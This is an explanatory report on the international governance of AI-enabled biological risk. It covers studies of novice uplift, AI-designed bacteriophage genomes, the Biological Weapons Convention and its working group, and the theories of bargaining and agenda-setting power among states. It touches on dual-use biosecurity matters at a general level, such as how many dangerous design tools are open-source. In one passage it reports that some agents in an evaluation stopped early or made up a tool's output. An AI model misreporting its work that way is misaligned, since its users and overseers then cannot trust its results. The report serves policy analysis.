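# International governance of AI-enabled biological risks and the states that shape its norms

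## What AI-enabled biological risk is and where its rules are made

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI systems help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, on purpose or by accident. Its international governance consists of the treaties, standards, export controls, national laws and company policies that states and firms use to try to contain it. No single body is in charge. Most of the institutions that deal with the risk are older than modern AI and took it up because it overlapped with their existing work on subjects such as weapons, outbreaks, genetic resources or trade.

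A few countries, above all the United States and China, hold most of the relevant capability. They have the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) and much of the most advanced biotechnology. Most other countries use what these states make. This concentration affects which norms emerge. A norm is a shared expectation, legally binding or not, of how states, companies or scientists should behave. The concentration also affects agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which proposals are discussed and how they are worded. How much of that power a leading state has depends on the forum, since membership and decision rules vary widely.

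### How AI enters biological risk

AI can contribute to biological harm by advising people or by helping them design DNA and proteins. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can gather and combine published knowledge, draft an experimental plan and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of everyday text, predict what a sequence will do or generate new ones.

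Concern about AI advice is mostly that people with little training might use it to do what once required a specialist. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, in practice the internet. Specialists are the main concern with AI design, since they might use it to make something that does not exist in nature.

That division is becoming less clear. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents, language models that operate software over many steps, can increasingly run some design workflows by themselves. This could let more people use design tools and let experts work through far more designs. The agents are still unreliable. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of fifteen general-purpose models on protein design, most models could find information and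 pick the right tool, and some could run a tool directly. They did worse on tasks that needed both biological theory and tool use, and several stopped early or made up a tool's output. Some of the models date from 2025, so current agents are probably better than these results suggest.

A plan or a digital sequence is still a long way from a working organism. Someone has to obtain materials and equipment, make the physical DNA, get it to function in living cells, and troubleshoot each failure. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) distinguish several achievements that public discussion tends to conflate: designing a functional protein, generating a whole genome, constructing a viable organism, and making a hazardous organism. A novel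 sequence need not be dangerous. They found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen from end to end and confirmed it in a laboratory.

The same review distinguishes between three types of user. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but are still limited by the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and facilities to put the information to practical use. States gain least relative to what they could already do, but even a modest gain may matter more in absolute terms because they have skilled staff and good laboratories.

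Advice is also generally easier to control than design. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse requests or close an account, but many biological design tools are free downloads that nobody can recall once others have copied them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Among the tools that the surveyors assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

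### The laboratory trial of novices

Early evidence on uplift came mostly from desk exercises. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain over using the internet alone. RAND, an American think-tank, had teams write attack plans and found no significant difference between those with a language model and those without. Laboratory studies were rare and very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates the human studies since 2023, including one laboratory study with eight participants and another with ten.

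In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large laboratory trial. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

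The five tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a low-risk virus as a stand-in. Participants received objectives and safety training but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The team's main outcome measure, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759).

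Results on single tasks were a little more favourable to AI. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and that 18% against 12% succeeded at producing the virus. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, at 16% against 18%. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. But when Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

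Too few people finished for the planned comparison to be very informative, so the team ran a post-hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. The team estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. The 1.4 figure is probably the best single estimate on the question for mid-2025 models, but it measures success at a single task and is little guide to whether AI helps people complete a whole sequence.

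The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect than at detecting a moderate one. The researchers designed it around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Outside specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had also been too optimistic about the novices, expecting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. Respondents also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold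 uplift.

AI gave novices a much larger advantage on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also from February, covered eight sets of computer-based tasks, and novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills, for which text is of limited use. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which gives this explanation some support. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis of the participants' transcripts by the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, also point to a simpler problem, which is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, had already said in Hindustan Times' *How AI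 tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The results across tasks fit this account fairly well. The AI group did worse only at assembling DNA, where the models had to analyse sequences and recommend materials and often got these wrong. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, which specialists had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill.

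If dexterity was the bottleneck, a better model changes little. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result may already be out of date, and Rodriguez and colleagues report more accurate advice from 2026 models. Their finding concerns only the advice, which a novice would still have to carry out correctly.

Other limits could make the study overstate or understate the risk. The team supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real offender would have to obtain, and the participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and training in using the models lasted only four hours, so the study may understate how much they can help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst-case estimate.

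### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

A landmark in the design pathway was published in *Science* on 6 August 2026. A team led by Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute, used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers synthesised and assembled 285 designs, of which 16 produced working phages. Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural phage used as the template, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to it. The hope is to use such phages to treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

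Sixteen out of 285 is about one in eighteen, a rate that is a serious obstacle only for those who can't build hundreds of genomes. The designs also stayed fairly close to natural phages. Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature spark medical hope* reports that the team trained the models further on about 14,000 genomes from the template's own family, and that some of the new phages differed from the nearest natural strain by 67 to 392 mutations. The researchers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* points out that the work does not demonstrate that generative AI can create a human pathogen.

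The paper is the first to show that a model can write an entire working viral genome. In a commentary published alongside it, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material, in place of voluntary safeguards.

Neither result shows what an untrained person could do with a 2026 model, especially one that can operate design tools. The Active Site trial tested untrained people using 2025 models and did not study design tools. Hie's team used design tools, but they were specialists with a well-equipped laboratory, working on viruses harmless to people.

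Developers' own tests do not yet show how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared the help novices got from its Beam model with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing model. The participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and Reflection says the results are not statistically significant. Its laboratory trials for more capable models are in their early stages.

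Results from trials of this kind will probably keep arriving after newer models have been released. A co-author of the Active Site study, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year, but notes that they cover only one threat, and that testing whether AI can help teams of experts with novel designs is harder and needs other methods. For now, anyone writing rules about current models has to extrapolate from results on older ones.

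### What the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the most widely accepted legal rule on the subject, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Nearly 190 states belong to it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Israel has never signed it, and Egypt has signed but not ratified it.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The ban covers every agent and toxin unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, so there is no list of forbidden organisms. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion.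 For example, a vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of a dangerous bacterium, but a weapons plant may not keep any, and no facility may keep far more than vaccine research could need.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers those designed with AI, and the parties do not need to amend it. It is less clear whether the convention covers the AI model itself. Software and sequence files are not biological agents, and the strongest argument for covering them is that a state which uses them to work towards a weapon is already "developing" one.

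The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) binds states, but much of the concern about uplift is about individuals. Article IV therefore requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all UN members, including those outside the BWC, to outlaw biological weapons activity by non-state actors. In both cases, the law that applies to individuals is national, and its quality varies by state.

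The BWC has no inspectorate and does not require parties to open their facilities, so nobody can check compliance. Parties are supposed to submit annual declarations, but many do not. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has a general purpose criterion, but it adds lists of chemicals, declarations and routine inspections. Negotiations on a comparable system for biology collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Since 2022, a Working Group of the BWC's parties has been negotiating measures to strengthen the convention, including verification.

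The ban is hard to verify partly because it is so broad. Whether work is legal depends on its purpose, and an inspector would often find the same cultures and records in a vaccine project as in the early stages of a weapons project. AI makes verification somewhat harder because more of the work can be done on computers, leaving fewer physical traces.

### Where the rules are made

The BWC's weaknesses leave other forums to settle questions such as which DNA orders a company should refuse, what a chatbot may explain, and who owes what to the country that supplied a virus sample. At least eight kinds of forum share this work.

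| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Whether its output binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 states | By consensus in practice, so one objection is enough to stop a decision | The treaty binds its parties; the conclusions of meetings carry political weight |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Nearly all states; the United States withdrew in January 2026 | Usually by consensus, with votes possible; adopting a treaty takes two-thirds | The International Health Regulations bind members that do not opt out; the Pandemic Agreement of 2025 will bind only states that ratify it; guidance does not bind |
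| Convention on Biological Diversity | 195 states and the European Union; the United States is not a party | By consensus, because the parties never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters | The treaty and its protocols bind those that ratify them; most decisions of the parties do not bind |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | National standards bodies, one per country, from more than 160 countries | Expert committees draft; approval takes two-thirds of the participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
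| Australia Group | 42 exporting states and the European Union; China and Russia are outside | By consensus | Not legally binding; members apply the common control lists through their own export laws |
| AI summits | Governments, companies and other guests whom the host invites | The host steers a text, and each government chooses whether to sign | Political commitments only |
| National regulators | One state, or the European Union for its members | By domestic law and procedure | Binding within the jurisdiction, and often in effect on foreign firms that want to sell there |
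| AI companies | The company alone | Management decides, sometimes with outside advice | Binding on users through terms and access controls; on the company only where a law or contract enforces it |

Influence works differently in each of these. Under a consensus rule, even the smallest party can block a text, but it can't get one adopted against a determined leading state. ISO members have equal formal votes, but experts nominated by national bodies, often from industry, draft the text. A country with no DNA synthesis firms may therefore have a vote but nobody helping to write the standard. States outside the Australia Group need export licences under control lists they had no part in writing. When a company withholds a biological capability from its model, or sets a capability threshold at which it adds safeguards, its decision applies to users in every country it serves without any vote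 by their governments.

Of the standing international bodies in the table, only the BWC and ISO include both China and the United States along with most other countries. The United States does not take part in the biodiversity convention or the WHO, as China does, and China is not in the Australia Group, to which the United States belongs. The BWC's prohibition is binding, but the convention has no way to verify compliance. ISO standards are voluntary for companies unless their governments or customers require them.

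## Which countries hold the capability and how it turns into influence

The United States has the largest share of nearly every measured AI resource, and China is usually second. Biological capability is spread more widely. Universities in dozens of countries build biological design tools, companies on several continents make DNA to order, and China leads on some research measures. The apparent gap between the two countries depends a good deal on the measure used.

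### Frontier models and computing power

The most quoted count of AI models comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the latest edition counts 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese companies, twice China's total for the year before. A model can be notable because it set a benchmark record, drew many citations or was widely used, so a narrow research model may count as much as a frontier model. The count is therefore a better measure of the breadth of each country's AI industry than of which country has the most capable models.

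The best American AI model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A percentage difference between scores is hard to translate into practical terms, though, and it changes whenever either side releases a better model. The gap in private AI investment is much larger. The Next Web reports $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, but these figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China.

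The American lead is much clearer in computing power. *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds up the performance of known AI chip clusters by location. In May 2025 about three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% was in China. Germany, Japan and France, which were strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose theirs.

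Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China a lower share, about 11% of AI computing power, measured in gigawatts of electricity and based on Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips. The difference is more likely to come from coverage than from the choice of unit. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* explains that the ownership data include chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which leaves out China's smaller chipmakers. Counting gigawatts should raise China's share, because Chinese chips tend to use more electricity for the same work. The estimates also have different dates, and a chip's owner need not be in the country where the chip runs. Both estimates put China's total between a seventh and a fifth of the American total.

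According to the same ownership data, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government therefore has legal authority over most of the world's supply, including some located in other countries.

Training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the models in Epoch AI's notable-model database, according to a chart by Dror Poleg updated in August 2026. Poleg divides the computing power for each multinational model equally among its countries.

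Some of this could change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, although more of them still live there than anywhere else. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita. The report's policy chapter describes more governments trying to build their own "sovereign" AI, but these efforts have not yet changed how large-scale computing is distributed.

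### Biological design tools

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, produced the broadest survey of design tools, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The team defined eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite. It then scored 57 of the most advanced tools on how useful their capabilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available they were.

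RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber. The finding that 61.5% of the most worrying tools are fully open-source, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites, therefore refers to eight of the 13 red tools. It is a reason to look closely at those eight, but it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

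The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. These counts don't show how concentrated the tools are, because a country with one tool counts as much as a country with two hundred. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the United States first and the United Kingdom third among contributors to the Index. It doesn't name the country in second place, which is probably China.

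Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* supports that guess. Epoch AI searched academic databases for papers that introduced biological models after September 2024, used language models to filter about 34,000 results, and ended with 1,196 biological models. The United States and China together account for most of them. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland have far fewer, and many other countries have a handful each. Among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, companies account for more than universities do, and the American share is larger than in the full set.

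These proportions are rough. Epoch AI could identify an organisation for only 865 of the models, and 249 of those were collaborations between countries. It assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, even if its researchers worked elsewhere. Pharmaceutical companies also build models that they never publish. Manlangit and colleagues tried to sort the 361 protein-engineering models in the Epoch AI data by the corresponding author's address, but could place only 103, of which 42 were American and 11 British. Their hackathon paper omits some of the most influential tools, so it is at best a check on the general picture.

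Concentration in this field also has a different cause. The largest biological models used about a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier language model, and Epoch AI considers data a tighter constraint than computing. Zakaria argues that export controls on chips may not affect many tools, because developers can build them with modest hardware and open datasets.

About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's dataset are adapted from existing ones. Of these 253 adapted models, 58 started from ESM-2, a protein model that Meta released openly. A laboratory in a country with no large AI company can do serious work by adapting an open model like this. But it then depends on an American firm's decision to release that model, and later firms might not release theirs.

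### DNA suppliers and biological research

DNA synthesis is harder to measure because suppliers seldom publish how much they make. The best-known estimate comes from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders. The group has long said that its members hold about 80% of world gene synthesis capacity, but this estimate is old and isn't broken down by country.

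A breakdown of DNA suppliers by country would be awkward to produce, because counting by factory, headquarters or shareholder would give different results. GenScript, one of the largest suppliers, has major operations in both New Jersey and Nanjing and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. GeneArt makes DNA in Regensburg, Germany, for an American parent, Thermo Fisher. It is fairly safe to say that the big suppliers are in the United States, China and Europe, and that most other countries import at least their longer or more difficult sequences.

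China does best on measures of published research. The Critical Technology Tracker, run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think-tank, assigns the most highly cited tenth of papers in each field to countries by the authors' institutions. In its 2024 edition China led in synthetic biology by a wide margin, while the United States led in genetic engineering and in vaccines and medical countermeasures. The boundaries between these fields depend partly on the search terms used, so the institute's definitions may explain some of the split. Citation counts are also higher for countries whose researchers cite one another heavily.

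Patent rankings also depend on which patents are counted. In AI, Stanford HAI finds that China produces more patents and the United States more of the high-impact ones. Biotechnology is probably similar, because Chinese applicants file many patents at home, while the United States has usually led in counts limited to patents filed in several countries.

China's position ranges from a distant second in computing power to a clear first in some kinds of biological research. The United States is well ahead in computing power and frontier models, the measures that matter for a rule about what hosted chatbots may explain. A rule about DNA orders needs the cooperation of suppliers in China and Europe as well as the United States. No small group of governments could enforce a rule about freely downloadable design tools, though the United States and China could affect how many new ones appear.

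### How capability becomes influence at the negotiating table

Political scientists have described several ways a state with more resources can get what it wants without outvoting other states. Most of the main accounts come from trade and product regulation, and none concerns AI or biosecurity, so they need some adjustment.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised studies that measured power by looking at who won recorded decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by reinforcing values and procedures that confine discussion to harmless subjects. In one of their examples, a professor means to object to a policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent because he expects no support and fears a mark against him, so the minutes show no disagreement. Similarly, a government might privately want binding limits on the release of biological models but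 never propose them because it expects the countries where the developers are based to refuse.

Raymond Wolfinger objected in 1971 that countless things don't happen, and that a researcher can pick whichever omission suits the theory. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, published the same year, offers a partial answer by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several companies, adopted pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962, although the company had done little open lobbying. A claim about why an issue is missing from an agenda is therefore more credible when a comparison supports it. For biosecurity, the natural comparison is between forums that a leading state belongs to and forums that it has left or never joined.

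Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines why world trade talks still favoured the United States and the European Community when every member could formally block a decision. He attributes this partly to how texts were drafted. The two usually agreed on a text first, then brought a few dozen delegations into closed meetings, and finally presented the full membership with a package that was difficult to reopen. The consensus rule also helped them learn which proposals weaker states could tolerate.

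The other part of this influence is the ability to leave an agreement. At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, the United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement. Other countries could still veto the package, but a country that rejected it would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, which would have been ruinous.

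Later events showed limits to this. John Odell and Susan Sell trace how a coalition of developing countries in 2001 recast drug patents as a public health question and obtained a declaration that the United States had at first resisted. The next trade round stalled for years, partly because large developing countries would not accept the terms on offer. Steinberg's points about drafting apply fairly well to the BWC, but his point about exit hardly applies, because the convention offers no market access that a leading state could threaten to take away, and a state that left a ban on biological weapons would attract suspicion.

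Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), puts less weight on procedure. In his account, governments want international rules close to their domestic ones because changing domestic rules is costly, and states with large home markets are best able to hold out. If the great powers agree with each other and with everyone else, they produce a harmonised standard. If they agree but others object, they enforce a "club" standard through a smaller body that suits them. If they disagree, the result is either rival standards, each with its own followers, or a sham standard that nobody enforces. His example of rivalry is genetically modified food, on which the United States and the European Union never settled their differences.

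Critics often say that market size alone is too crude a measure of influence. David Bach and Abraham Newman argued in 2007 that a large market gives a state influence only if its regulators have the expertise and legal authority to use it. Drezner's theory also treated the United States and the European Union as the great powers. Replacing Europe with China is reasonable for AI, but the theory was about access to consumers. It less clearly applies to security rules, where a state may refuse an otherwise attractive deal because it distrusts inspection.

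### Influence through standards, markets and acting alone

Those who organise early have more influence over technical standards. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their experience with international standards bodies. European firms tended to hear about proposals sooner and to feel they had more influence over them. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to the fact that most European countries have one national body that gathers industry's views and presents them internationally, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations. American firms did much better in financial reporting, where one body dominates American standard-setting.

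Timing matters because a standard is easier to change as a draft than after adoption. ISO members who join late mostly vote on text that others wrote. The theory explains who shapes a standard better than it explains whether anyone follows it. A company with a dominant product can make its own practice the standard in practice, and a government can decline to require the official one.

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains how a rule can spread without international negotiation. A company that wants to sell in the European Union must follow European rules there, and it follows them everywhere if making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Bradford lists five conditions: a large market, regulators with the capacity to act, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot easily move elsewhere (such as consumers, unlike capital), and a product that companies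 cannot sensibly vary between markets.

AI may not meet the last of these conditions. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the European Union while releasing them elsewhere, and any company that runs a model on its own servers can apply different settings by country. Biological safeguards may be an exception, because a developer that switched off its filters for dangerous requests outside Europe would gain few customers and would have to justify that decision after an incident.

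Market power can also push towards looser rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes the American government pressing allies to deregulate AI and threatening to leave international agreements. He doubts that the technological lead behind this pressure will last, since the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That may be right about models, but it is much less obviously right about computing power, which takes years to build. Influence based on chips and data centres should therefore last longer than influence based on having the best current model.

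In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argued that a state that seems to join an international arrangement voluntarily may gain only relative to being left out. When a few states go ahead together, they can make it impossible for others to keep things as they were. A state that would have preferred the old situation then joins as the lesser evil. Gruber called this go-it-alone power. One of his cases is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement after Canada and the United States had already made their own deal.

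Reluctant joiners are hard to tell from willing ones. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, asked for the talks himself, which fits Gruber's account but also fits a government that simply expected to benefit. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a state would have chosen if the old arrangement had still been available, and governments rarely leave good evidence of that.

### A worked example

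Simple arithmetic shows how drafting power, vetoes and unilateral action interact. Suppose that a biosecurity rule can lie anywhere from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (strict), and that each state prefers results nearer to its own ideal point. Under the consensus rule, a state with ideal point *r* accepts a proposed rule *x* if it is at least as close to *r* as current practice *q* is, or |*x* − *r*| ≤ |*q* − *r*|. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this type of bargaining in the 1970s.

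Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, current practice is 0.2, the leading state's ideal is 0.9 and a reluctant state's ideal is 0.4. The reluctant state will accept any rule up to 0.6, which is as far above its ideal as current practice is below it. The leading state would accept anything from 0.2 upwards. The strictest rule that can pass is therefore 0.6.

The outcome depends on who writes the proposal. If the leading state drafts it and the others can only accept or refuse, the leading state proposes 0.6. If the reluctant state drafts it, that state proposes its own ideal of 0.4, and the leading state accepts because 0.4 is still better than 0.2. The vetoes are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.2 is the effect of agenda-setting power.

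If a third state has an ideal of 0.15, it will refuse any rule above 0.2, because that would be further from its ideal than current practice, which is only 0.05 away. No rule stricter than 0.2 can then pass, whichever state drafts it, even though the other two states want one.

Finally, suppose the leading state stops negotiating and moves actual practice to 0.8 on its own, for example by imposing new conditions on what its companies sell. The other two states would like to go back, but the consensus rule that earlier held practice at 0.2 now lets the leading state block them. Any return to a looser rule needs its consent, and it refuses because 0.8 is only 0.1 from its ideal.

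| Situation | Current practice | Rules that every state accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideals of 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 if the leading state drafts, 0.4 if the reluctant state does |
| A third state joins, with an ideal of 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 only | 0.2 |
| The same three states, after the leading states act alone | 0.8 | 0.8 only | 0.8 |

States outside the lead still have some bargaining power in the last situation. The leaders usually lose something by acting alone, such as sales or diplomatic goodwill. If that loss is as bad for the leading state as moving another 0.1 from its ideal, imposing 0.8 alone is worth no more to it than an agreement at 0.7, and it would prefer any agreement between 0.7 and 0.8. The other states can bargain over that range if they do so before the leaders act.

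The last step works only if the other states cannot keep the old practice. This holds if the leading states are their only source of supply. If they have another supplier, the market divides. Say that suppliers in the leading states handle three-quarters of the world's orders at a strictness of 0.8, and the rest stay at 0.2. Average strictness is then 0.65, which looks respectable, but a person who wants to avoid the checks will order from the less strict suppliers.

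The condition holds best for frontier models that companies run on their own servers, because few firms can build and operate them. It holds partly for synthetic DNA, where a customer refused in one country may find a supplier in another. It mostly fails for open design tools, where a state can more easily push toward looser rules than stricter ones. A leading state whose ideal was 0.1 could loosen the rules in practice without anyone's agreement, because a single open release by one of its developers would reach every country at once and could not be reversed by a later vote.

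## The Biological Weapons Convention's working group and its planned science body

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) comes closest to the bargaining model above, because its parties decide by consensus. Its Working Group is negotiating a package of reforms, including a science body that would be the convention's first permanent arrangement for studying new technology such as AI. By early December 2026 the parties had provisionally accepted most of the wording but adopted none of it.

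Most of the public detail comes from one analyst, Richard Guthrie, who attends the open meetings and publishes daily reports. His account of this stage begins with CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). He does not see everything that happens in private, and he labels his own opinions.

### From the failed protocol to the last session

In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 on-site and off-site measures that might help verify the ban. The parties then negotiated a binding protocol in the Ad Hoc Group until the United States rejected it in 2001. The group worked by consensus, so the other states could not finish the protocol without the United States, although some wanted to continue.

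Verification returned to the agenda in 2022 at the Ninth Review Conference. All the parties meet at Review Conferences every five years to make the convention's main decisions. At this one, they set up the Working Group and gave it seven topics: cooperation under Article X, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for states facing a biological attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. They also decided in principle to create two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to support peaceful cooperation. In the final week, negotiators kept cutting details about the science body in the hope of reaching agreement, so the Working Group had to work out most of the design.

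The group received 15 working days a year for four years, and the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. An early result looked likely in 2024, when many states backed a Special Conference to adopt the two bodies ahead of the rest of the package. Russia stopped the plan near the end of the December 2024 session by presenting an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a working paper, but this made no difference because a Special Conference would also have needed consensus.

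The Working Group missed its target a year later. In December 2025 delegates got through 20 pages of the chair's 29-page draft and agreed on about half of the text. The following Monday, the annual meeting of the parties opened and closed on the same day, the third year in a row without a substantive debate. UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office, records that the parties adopted an agenda but could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of procedure. The report does not identify the objector, but CBW Events identifies Russia, which objected to the terms on which observers could take part, as it had in 2023 and 2024.

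The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025), which delegations failed to adopt, had set aside time for general debate on the first two days and for an update from the Working Group's chair. Delegations submitted their statements in writing instead. The chair had also ruled out general statements at the Working Group's session the week before, to keep delegates working on the text. A government that wanted to raise AI as a separate subject could therefore do so only in a written paper or at a side event.

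The group met again in February and August 2026, which left five of its 60 meeting days. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the tenth session, the last under the mandate, for 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting should follow on 14–16 December. Neither had taken place by 4 December. If the group adopts a report, it goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which could reopen the text. The chair has suggested that this conference put parts of the package into effect at once, because some measures might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032.

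### How delegates make the text

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, controls the draft. He built it from papers by the "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who were each responsible for a topic. The draft has three annexes, one on the seven topics and one on each of the two new bodies.

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains the colour code that delegates use to track which passages they have accepted. A passage turns yellow when they accept it in informal consultations and green when they accept it in the formal plenary. Everything else stays uncoloured, with rival proposals in square brackets. Even green text is agreed only *ad referendum*, meaning that a state may withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the document as a whole fails.

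When delegates cannot agree, Meyer asks one or two of them to take the problem to a small group and return with new wording. In August 2026 he announced seven such groups, and five reported back, on sanctions, confidence-building, verification, the cooperation fund and science. The groups mostly met in private and at the same time, which was hard for delegations with only one person present.

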